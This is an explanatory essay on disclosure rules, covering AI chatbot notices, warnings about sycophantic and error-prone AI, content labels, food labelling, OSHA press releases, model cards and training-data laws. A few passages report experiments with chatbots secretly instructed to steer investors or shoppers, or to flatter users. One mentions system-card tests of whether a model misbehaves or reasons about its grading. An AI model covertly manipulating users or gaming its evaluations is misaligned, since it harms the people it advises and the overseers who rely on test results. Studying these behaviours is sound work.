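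Other investors could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and secretly instructed to promote one of the two providers. Some knew only that it was an AI adviser. Others learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which provider the investor chose. A further group got advice from a human participant who they knew earned a commission.

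| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Human with a commission, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

The bank's chatbot steered people about as strongly as the neutral one. When the chatbots promoted the worse provider, their effects differed by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 4), so the experiment can't rule out that the disclosure weakened the steering by 8 or 9 points. But the neutral chatbot had lowered the share of good choices by 29 points, so halving its effect, as in the political trial, would have meant a difference of about 14.5 points, which is unlikely given this result.

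The two disclosures gave people different information. Participants in the political trial knew which position the chatbot would defend and could read its instructions. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank had money at stake, but not which provider earned it the bonus or that anyone had instructed the chatbot to promote one. An investor advised to choose A could suspect that A paid the bank, but could equally suppose that the bank was recommending the cheaper fund.

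Another difference is that a voter who distrusts a chatbot's case for a flat tax can keep their original opinion, while an investor who distrusts advice about fees still has to do the calculation. Even among people who had invested enough for B to be the better choice, the share who chose it was 88 percent without advice but only 48 percent when the bank's chatbot recommended A.

The finance experiment's design also makes its result less conclusive. No group used the bank's chatbot without learning of the bank's interest. If the bank's name made people more trusting and the bonus made them less so, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also ran the treatments on different days instead of dividing people among them at the same time, which makes it more likely that the groups differed in other ways.

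A disclosure can fail even when it reveals which way the adviser is pushing. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro in which a chatbot steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. In the coin-jar experiment on conflicted advisers, people who knew which way the advice was biased also did not discount it enough.

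Flattery seems particularly hard to discount. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third was warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth was also told that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

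The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. But neither warning significantly changed how sure people were they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling.

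The confidence intervals still allow for the warnings having made people less sure they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the experiment does not prove the warnings were useless. It does suggest that any protection was slight, and people who trust a chatbot less may wrongly assume it has also stopped influencing them.

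One strong result therefore supports intent disclosure, but it comes from political questions where people could keep the opinion they already had. That is a good reason to test intent disclosure on shopping and financial advice before relying on it there.

### When people do not already know

Identity notices have had much larger effects in phone calls. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that offers drivers loads to carry. When the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, driver response rates fell by about 11 percent. A driver who hears a voice offering work has less reason to suspect a machine than someone who opens a chat window.

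An earlier experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019), found a far bigger drop. It studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80 percent when the chatbot identified itself before the conversation. The experiment took place years before most people had used a fluent chatbot, so the figure is better evidence of attitudes then than of what a notice would do now.

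These results also show why a law is needed. A chatbot app loses nothing by displaying a banner if all its users already know it is an AI. But a company that loses sales or responses when it discloses that people are talking to an AI has a reason not to tell them, and if it does, competitors that don't will have an advantage.

A company could also comply fully with a notice rule but weaken the notice's effect by making its AI's voice more lifelike. Xu and colleagues found that filler words and interjections, such as "um" and "oh", made drivers more likely to respond and to say they would take the order. These words also reduced the effect of the disclosure.

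None of this shows that the drivers who stopped responding were better off. Some may have avoided a conversation they didn't want, and others may have missed a well-paid load. But the notice gave them a choice they would not otherwise have known they had. As AI agents make more calls and send more emails for businesses, Article 50 will probably matter more to the people these agents contact than to those who deliberately open a chatbot.

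### Labels on articles and images

People often can't tell whether AI made an article or a photograph, so they can learn something new from a label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested labeling on 3,861 adults in Great Britain, drawn at random from postal addresses through a survey panel. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

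Readers who saw the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. Their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation did not change. The text was the same with or without the label, so the lower rating did not reflect a difference in accuracy. A label like this makes people a little more sceptical of AI-written articles, whether true or false.

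The survey took place in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI. The penalty was smaller among those who had first read a short explanation of the technology, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the reason. The penalty may well have shrunk since then.

Wang and colleagues also note a risk they did not test, that people may trust unlabelled content too much. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a paper on a new design for such labels, describes an experiment on this by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. According to its summary, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims accompanying them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants were treating a label about an image's origin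 as evidence of whether the claim was true.

That mistake is worse when labelling is incomplete. LeeYouk also reports Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk contexts had a platform label.

Suppose 30 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 10 of those 30. Of the 90 unlabeled images, 20 are AI-made, or more than one in five. A viewer who assumes an unlabeled image is a real photograph will often be wrong, and may be more confident than if the platform had used no labels.

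Creators have reason to avoid labels too. LeeYouk also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. Unless platforms can detect AI content reliably, labels will tend to penalise honest creators and leave dishonest ones looking more authentic.

### Whether to keep reminding people

One argument for periodic reminders is that some conversations last for hours. Someone who knows that a companion is software may give it little thought after five hours of affectionate messages. Children and people who are confused or unwell may have a weaker grasp of the fact from the start. A reminder also interrupts the session, and the break that California's law recommends could do a teenager good even if they already know the companion isn't human.

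The trials of single notices don't settle whether this works. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied one short conversation about politics, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied one conversation of eight turns about a personal conflict. Neither study followed people through a months-long relationship with a chatbot.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders could do harm. They explain why in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They base their argument on other research and did not test reminders in a trial.

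Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond that lawmakers hope it will weaken. Each reminder may also make someone who sees a chatbot as their only source of support feel more alone. They warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

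The first part of the argument is well supported, since the trials also found that telling people what they already know changes little. The claim that reminders cause distress is plausible but untested. The fact that a reminder is short and true does not show that it is harmless.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt when the user is lonely or distressed, and they want research into when operators should pause reminders. If they are right, the timing in current rules is a problem. A three-hour timer goes off whether the user is discussing a film or a bereavement. The European Commission asks for reminders suited to the context, but it lists emotional distress among the situations where they are likely to be necessary.

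Companion services could run that research quite easily. They could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, then compare users' distress, time spent chatting and contact with other people over several months. Until someone does, the case for regular reminders is strongest for children and people who seem confused about what they are talking to. For a lonely adult who knows they are talking to an AI, a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever they ask would satisfy their right to know with less risk of hurting them.

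### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots also warn that they can make mistakes. Users may know this without knowing which answer is wrong, so the warning is useful only if it leads them to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on three separate things: whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it in the end.

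Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches reviewed. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning.

Helping people check the AI's answers worked better. Source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they made it easier to look things up. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Telling people which kinds of case an AI system tended to get wrong helped them catch errors in three types of task, although Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for such targeted warnings is still limited.

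That evidence favours having a medical chatbot show a link to the official dosing table beside each dose it gives and, if testing has shown that it often gets children's doses wrong, a note saying so. A parent could act on that note immediately, whereas a permanent line saying that AI can make mistakes gives them no more reason to check the dose than to check anything else on the screen.

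## When publication changes the firm that discloses

A firm that must publish a bad figure may improve it before anyone reads it. If a yogurt maker cuts the sugar in its yogurt to avoid a warning label, everyone who buys it eats less sugar, including people who never look at labels.

### Why firms act before their customers do

Lost sales are the most obvious worry. A manufacturer can guess how shoppers will react to a warning, and it stands to lose more if a rival's product doesn't carry one. Investors may also sell their shares if a published figure suggests that fines or clean-up costs are coming, workers may quit or ask for more pay, and business customers may find another supplier.

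Managers also dislike embarrassment, even when it costs the firm little money. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients feared appearing in an OSHA press release more than being fined. Having to measure a problem can also bring it to managers' attention.

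Firms in Chile changed their recipes without waiting for customers to react to new food warning labels. The government settled the details of the labels in June 2015, a year before they became compulsory. By 22 May 2016, large companies had already reformulated 1,550 foods, according to an *El Mercurio* headline that *Beyond Consumer Switching* (Alé-Chilet and Moshary, 2022) cites.

Once labels are on the shelves, it is harder to tell whether people are buying less sugar because they switched products or because the products changed. Researchers can separate the two by recalculating the sugar in each purchase with the old recipes. In an invented example, shoppers used to buy ten boxes of cereal A, with 100 grams of sugar each, and ten of cereal B, with 50 grams each. After a label law, they buy eight of A and twelve of B, and the maker of A has cut its sugar to 80 grams per box.

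| | Sugar bought |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 10 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 g |
| After the law, using the old recipes | 8 × 100 + 12 × 50 = 1,400 g |
| After the law, using the new recipes | 8 × 80 + 12 × 50 = 1,240 g |

Shoppers' choices account for 100 grams of the fall and the new recipe for the other 160.

### What buyers did and what makers did

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries, published between 1990 and 2014. Some of the studies measured what people ate or bought, and a few measured what manufacturers put in the food.

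| | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8 to −4.4 | 31 |
| Buyers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7 to −3.5 | 13 |
| Buyers: vegetables | +13.5% | 2.4 to 24.6 | 5 |
| Makers: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3 to −0.6 | 4 |
| Makers: artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1 to −37.5 | 3 |

The cut in trans fat is far larger than any change in buyers' behavior, but the estimate rests on three results, and the true effect could be little more than half as big. Labels also may not have caused the whole cut, because trans fat was under other pressures. New York City, for example, banned it from restaurants during this period.

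The estimates for buyers are probably too high, because many of the studies were not randomised. In the randomised trials in the Cochrane review of calorie labels, people chose only 1.8 percent fewer calories when labels were shown.

Manufacturers did not significantly change the calories, saturated fat, sugar or fibre in their products, though few studies measured this. Dariush Mozaffarian, the meta-analysis's senior author, points out in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which makers may find easier to change than ingredients naturally present in food. A baker, for example, can switch frying fats more easily than cut a doughnut's calories, which would require making a different product.

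### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged foods to carry a warning on the front for each limit they exceed on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid foods included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Chile tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019.

In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) followed 94 breakfast cereals using sales records from Walmart's Chilean stores and nutrition tables from before and after the law. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26 percent relative to unlabelled ones. The fall was about 40 percent and lasted for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories, but it faded after six months for those they already thought of as high in calories.

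Makers therefore had a good reason to avoid the label, and some did so by only just meeting the limits. Of the 55 cereals over the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had come under it by 2018, with eight of them clustered at 350 kilocalories. Nine of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit also came under it, six of them with between 20 and 22.5 grams.

Economists call this bunching, and it results from using a single cut-off. A maker that cuts a cereal from 355 to 349 kilocalories gets rid of the label, while one that cuts a cereal from 450 to 400 still has to print it. Even so, the average sugar content of cereals fell by 11.5 percent and the average calorie content by 2.8 percent, weighted by pre-law sales.

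Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to estimate what the new recipes were worth to shoppers. When only shoppers could respond to the labels, they gained the equivalent of 1.1 percent of what they spent on cereal, mostly through better health. When makers could also change their prices and recipes, the gain was 70 percent larger, even though some of the tastier cereals became more expensive. The model assumes that reformulated cereals taste the same as before, so the gain is smaller if they taste worse.

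The model also suggests that the best limit for informing shoppers differs from the best limit for changing firms. A government that ignored makers' responses would choose the limit from which shoppers learned the most about which cereals were healthy. Shoppers learn less from a lower limit, but makers have a harder target to meet, and in the model the lower limit cut sugar intake by a further 38 percent and raised shoppers' gains by 20 percent.

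Cereal is a middling case. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to other foods and found that the sugar people bought per dollar spent fell by 9 percent, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams. They recalculated purchases with the 2016 recipes and found that shoppers and makers had both contributed to the drop. Nearly all the yogurts over the sugar limit came under it, but fewer than 10 percent of the cookies did. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. By 2021, after the limits had tightened, makers of products that were cheap to change had reformulated them again to fall just under the new limits.

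It is hard to say how much of this was due to disclosure. The law covered the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group of products to compare with. It also banned labelled foods from schools and from advertising aimed at children under 14. The maker of a chocolate cereal therefore had a strong reason to avoid the label even if no parent read it.

### Naming one workplace to change others

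OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of American workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off ($40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest). The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines and described what the inspectors had found. OSHA did not tell the public about the cut-off.

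That cut-off gave the economist Matthew Johnson something close to an experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that it is far more likely to appear in the local paper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the later safety records of other workplaces in the same industry and area as the fined factory. If those records differed sharply depending on which side of the cut-off the fine fell, publicity was the likely cause.

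After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

The estimate of 210 inspections is so large because a press release reaches many firms at once. The effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometres. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) reports that workplaces within that radius improved on average 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. At that rate, about 280 workplaces would account for the 210 inspections (280 × 0.75 = 210). An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative minimum of 40 inspections, which is still a lot for one press release, so the figure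 depends heavily on the method of calculation.

Serious accidents also fell. This makes it less likely that managers had merely become better at passing inspections, because a death or a mass hospitalisation is much harder to hide than a missing guardrail.

In the 2017 draft, workplaces in areas with strong unions improved a great deal, whether or not they were unionised, while those in areas with weak unions did not improve. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid trouble with workers, who could use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If managers had improved safety because the news reminded them that OSHA hands out large fines, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved too. The two explanations overlap, though, because workers can trigger an inspection by complaining, and a union makes it easier to complain.

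Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, which other suppliers would presumably have noticed.

### When firms report their own figures

OSHA's press releases described what its own inspectors had seen. The Toxics Release Inventory, the US database of toxic chemicals released by factories, mines and power stations, uses figures that the polluters report themselves. According to the EPA (2025), reported releases fell by 54 percent over 25 years while the American economy grew by 75 percent.

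Even if the figures are right, publication didn't cause all of that decline. The EPA (2024) reports that in the ten years to 2022, metal mines contributed most to the decline by disposing of less waste on land, and power stations drove the fall in air pollution. Door County Pulse reports that coal- and oil-fired power stations released less acid and mercury in the decade to 2015 because of a switch to other fuels, new pollution controls and environmental regulations. A power company that replaced coal with gas because gas was cheaper would have reported the same improvement even if nobody had published its emissions.

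Plants also often calculate the figures rather than measure them. The National Academies describe plants working out a release by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. A small error in either amount can greatly change the result. If a plant buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent and estimates that 990 tonnes ended up in its paint, it reports a release of 10 tonnes. If the paint really contains 980 tonnes, the release is 20 tonnes. An honest error of about 1 percent in the paint estimate can therefore halve the reported release.

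The EPA looks for errors, contacts plants about suspicious figures and can take enforcement action. But its air monitors have not always recorded falls as large as plants reported. Researchers have also checked the figures against Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many large data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Invented numbers tend not to fit this pattern. Plants' early figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, though Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found evidence that the lead figures had become more accurate.

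Passing this test is only weak evidence that the reported numbers are accurate, because multiplying every number in such a set by the same amount doesn't change the pattern of first digits. If every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the data would still pass.

Errors can also make a place look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it wasn't real. The alarming data had been on the EPA's public website, but it had caused no outcry or enforcement action. A company has little reason to improve a figure, or even to correct it, if nobody looks at it.

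### What makes a firm improve honestly

A firm that has to publish a bad figure can leave it alone, improve what the figure measures, or only make the figure look better. If it cares only about money, it will do whichever costs least. With these invented costs, the same threat of losing $1 million can produce three different results.

| | Leave the figure alone | Improve the product or process | Make the figure look better | Cheapest choice |
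|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt maker | $1m | $0.2m | $0.5m | Improve the yogurt |
| Cookie maker | $1m | $3m | $1.5m | Print the warning |
| Chemical plant | $1m | $3m | $0.1m | Change the estimate |

The pressure on a firm to improve a published figure depends on who pays attention to it. Strong unions increased that pressure on employers near a publicised workplace, and shoppers increased it on makers of cereals that had seemed healthy. The pressure also depends on whether people can compare firms. Chile measures every solid food per 100 grams, so a maker can't avoid a label by choosing a smaller portion. AI developers that choose their own tests can more easily avoid an unflattering comparison.

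Raising the pressure is not enough. If customers became twice as angry about the chemical plant's emissions, leaving the figure alone would cost $2 million, but changing the estimate would still be the cheapest choice. The plant will cut its pollution only if doing so becomes cheaper than both alternatives. A regulator could measure emissions at the chimney, which would make the figure harder to manipulate, or help the plant find a cheaper way to clean up.

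A firm can manipulate what it discloses without reporting a false number. American food makers can print "zero" for trans fat if a serving contains less than 0.5 grams, according to *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each gets 2 grams of trans fat from food labelled as having none. The maker of a biscuit with 0.6 grams per serving could print "zero" after removing a little of the fat or declaring a smaller serving. Similarly, a surgeon whose death rate is public could lower it by turning away the sickest patients.

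Firms can also make the information harder to use. After Brazil tightened its rules on "trans-fat-free" claims, the share of foods whose ingredient lists suggested they might contain industrial trans fat fell by 14 percent between 2010 and 2013. But *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil*, which compared thousands of products in two supermarkets, also found that makers were using specific names for the ingredient less often and vague ones, such as "vegetable fat", more often. This would have made trans fat harder for shoppers to spot in the foods that still contained it.

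Substitution is harder to judge, because the replacement may be better, worse or less well understood. Barahona and colleagues found little sign that Chilean food manufacturers cut one regulated nutrient by adding another, and reformulated foods usually improved on several at once. But Chile's labels did not cover the sweeteners that replaced sugar in yogurt and juice. Anyone who thinks children should eat fewer sweeteners will see this substitution as a drawback of the policy.

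Mexico's labels warn about sweeteners as well as sugar. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* found that the share of breads and cereals with any warning fell from 100 to 61 percent after the labels came in, while sweeteners became less common in dairy products and cereal-based desserts. The study had no comparison group, but manufacturers seem to have responded to what the labels covered. A regulator can therefore discourage a known substitute by requiring a warning about it, although each added warning gives shoppers more to read.

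## Model cards and published safety reports

The idea of the model card came partly from the food label. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a short, standardised document with each AI model. A typical card describes the model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. For example, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a warning that a summarising model may ignore everything after the first 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, a limit that matters to anyone summarising a 40-page contract.

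The system cards that AI labs publish cover much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave and whether it reasons about how it will be graded. Six days later, OpenAI revised the section on alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intended. It clarified which tests it had built after training and added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A reader of only the first version could easily have taken the results as stronger evidence than they were.

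### Who can use a model card

Suppose a developer reports that its model gets drug doses wrong in 0.5 percent of tests in English and 4 percent in Polish. How useful those figures are depends on who reads them.

| Reader | What they could do with the figure |
|---|---|
| Patient using a chatbot built on the model | Check doses with a pharmacist, if they know which model the chatbot uses and find its card |
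| Hospital buying software | Choose another product, or demand a lower error rate in the contract |
| Company building a medical app | Switch off dosing answers in Polish |
| Researcher | Repeat the test and try other languages |
| Journalist | Compare the figure with the developer's advertising |
| Investor | Very little, unless the errors could lead to lawsuits or lost sales |
| Health official | Ask for the full results and find out whether other models have the same fault |

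*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that no single report can satisfy all its readers. Investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, while governments need to know about its effects on society. A model's benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. This point about readers is hard to dispute, although Allison-Hope and Wallace have an interest in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on corporate AI disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

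Of the people listed in the table, the patient is the least likely to read the card. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, want disclosure to help users decide for themselves whether to trust an AI system. But they acknowledge that requiring a disclosure doesn't make it useful or understandable, and that too much detail can overwhelm people and lower their trust. OpenAI tries to address this by publishing a short safety overview of Astra that refers interested readers to the full card. Even so, most users will benefit from a card only if a buyer, an app developer or a journalist reads and acts on it.

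### What developers write and what they leave out

In October 2022, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted 74,970 models. Liang and colleagues found that only 43 percent had a model card, but that those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then searched all 32,111 cards for the usual sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
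|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more willing to describe how they had built a model than where it failed. When they reported test results, they usually gave one overall score, which can hide a serious problem for a particular group. In the drug-dose example, the hospital could not have learned the error rate for its Polish-speaking patients from a single rate covering all languages.

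Software used to build the models filled in about 85 percent of the environmental sections automatically, so adding the measurement to developers' tools may work better than asking developers to remember to do it.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect which models people use. In November 2022, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

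The results differed between two batches of models. Downloads of the 16 models that got cards in the second week rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison models showed no significant change. But downloads of the 26 models that got cards a week earlier rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as the 2.4 percent for their comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

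Downloads are also a strange way to judge a card. An honest account of a model's limits should put off people whose needs the model doesn't meet, and this trial would have counted each lost download as a failure. Nobody measured whether the people who read the new cards chose more suitable models.

Later evidence shows a similar imbalance in what developers write. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces a given output. The sample is too small, and the method too different, to show how much cards have improved since 2022.

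### Scoring the large developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford, scores companies that build large general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six.

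The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports and gave them credit for facts they had never published. In 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, which scored below average.

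Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was still among the top three scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but because the indicators changed, it is hard to say how much of each drop came from the company disclosing less.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which are more likely than ordinary users to ask for documentation before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one, rather like the Chilean cereal makers who cut just enough sugar to lose the warning label.

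No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which undermines much of what companies do publish. If the questions in a medical exam were in a model's training data, the model may score 95 percent from memory and do much worse with a real patient. A hospital comparing two published scores can't tell whether the higher one comes from a better model or from one trained on more of the test questions.

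The Index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether their disclosures are true or their models safe. It also can't show what the new state laws have changed, because it scored models from before 2026, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### From the goal of a disclosure to what it requires

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why laws on disclosing training data may achieve little. The law may require information that doesn't serve its goal (the specification gap). It may go unenforced, with nobody making companies comply or checking what they publish (the enforcement gap). Even accurate information may change nothing (the impact gap).

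The specification gap affects a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. The developer's published statement that its data may include copyrighted works is true but doesn't answer her question. She needs a way to ask whether a particular item is in the data, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. They work out the minimum needed for each of several goals.

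| Goal | Minimum information needed |
|---|---|
| Choose AI products that don't use personal data | A statement of whether the data include personal information |
| Find out whether a developer used your name or likeness | Membership access |
| Find out whether a developer used your book | Membership access |
| Check that a model had not already seen its test questions | Membership access |
| Judge whether the data represent the whole population | A large random sample of the data, or all of it |
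| Choose AI made by fairly paid workers | Details of who collected and labelled the data and what they earned |

In January 2026, Shen and colleagues reported that no policy they examined required membership access. Providing it would be expensive and could reveal how a company trains its models. Shen and colleagues hope that better technical methods will eventually let people check whether a model used their data without seeing the training data.

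Information about training data is sometimes a poor guide to whether a model is fair. Balanced data don't guarantee a fair model, and developers can compensate for unbalanced data by giving extra weight to under-represented groups during training. A regulator worried that an AI system treats older job applicants unfairly would learn more from testing it on applications that differ only in age than from reading about its training data.

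### What enforcement of food labels was like

US enforcement of nutrition labels is a poor example for AI laws to follow. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48 percent had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped using random sampling to check labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

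Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a misleading label, though some consumers have sued under state laws. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over how it marketed a pomegranate drink. But a competitor will usually sue only when a false label reduces its sales, so these lawsuits miss many of the errors that matter to shoppers.

This record shows that governments may not check even simple claims about products that any competent laboratory can test. It doesn't prove that food labels are useless. Makers still cut trans fat when they had to disclose it, and we can infer little about the accuracy of a label's fat figure from an error in its vitamin figure.

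Claims about training data are far harder to test. A model may have memorised a passage without producing it when someone asks. It can also produce a passage that wasn't in its training data by combining fragments of others. So the novelist can't prove that a developer used her book, or rule it out, just by questioning the model.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The first version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give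 the number of data points as a general range.

The law doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state attorney general could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Authors could sue too, but they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose its use of their work, not just because the developer used it.

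A developer therefore has good reason to say as little as it can. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright lawsuit, which is 600,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of the disclosure law. A company's lawyers would have to be very confident about its data before advising it to publish a detailed list.

The first disclosures were cautious. OpenAI briefly described the broad types of source it uses, including public data, data from partners and data from users. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom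 of speech.

xAI also complained that the law doesn't explain how consumers would use the information. Shen and colleagues see this as an example of their specification gap, and there is a related problem even for consumers who know what they want. If every good model learned from most of the public internet, someone who objects to that has nothing else to choose.

Companies may also disclose too much to be safe. When the United States made food companies label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it was less risky than leaving it out. As a result, people with a sesame allergy had fewer foods to buy. A statement that a dataset "may include" copyrighted material is a similar precaution. It protects the developer whatever is in the data, so an author learns almost nothing from it.

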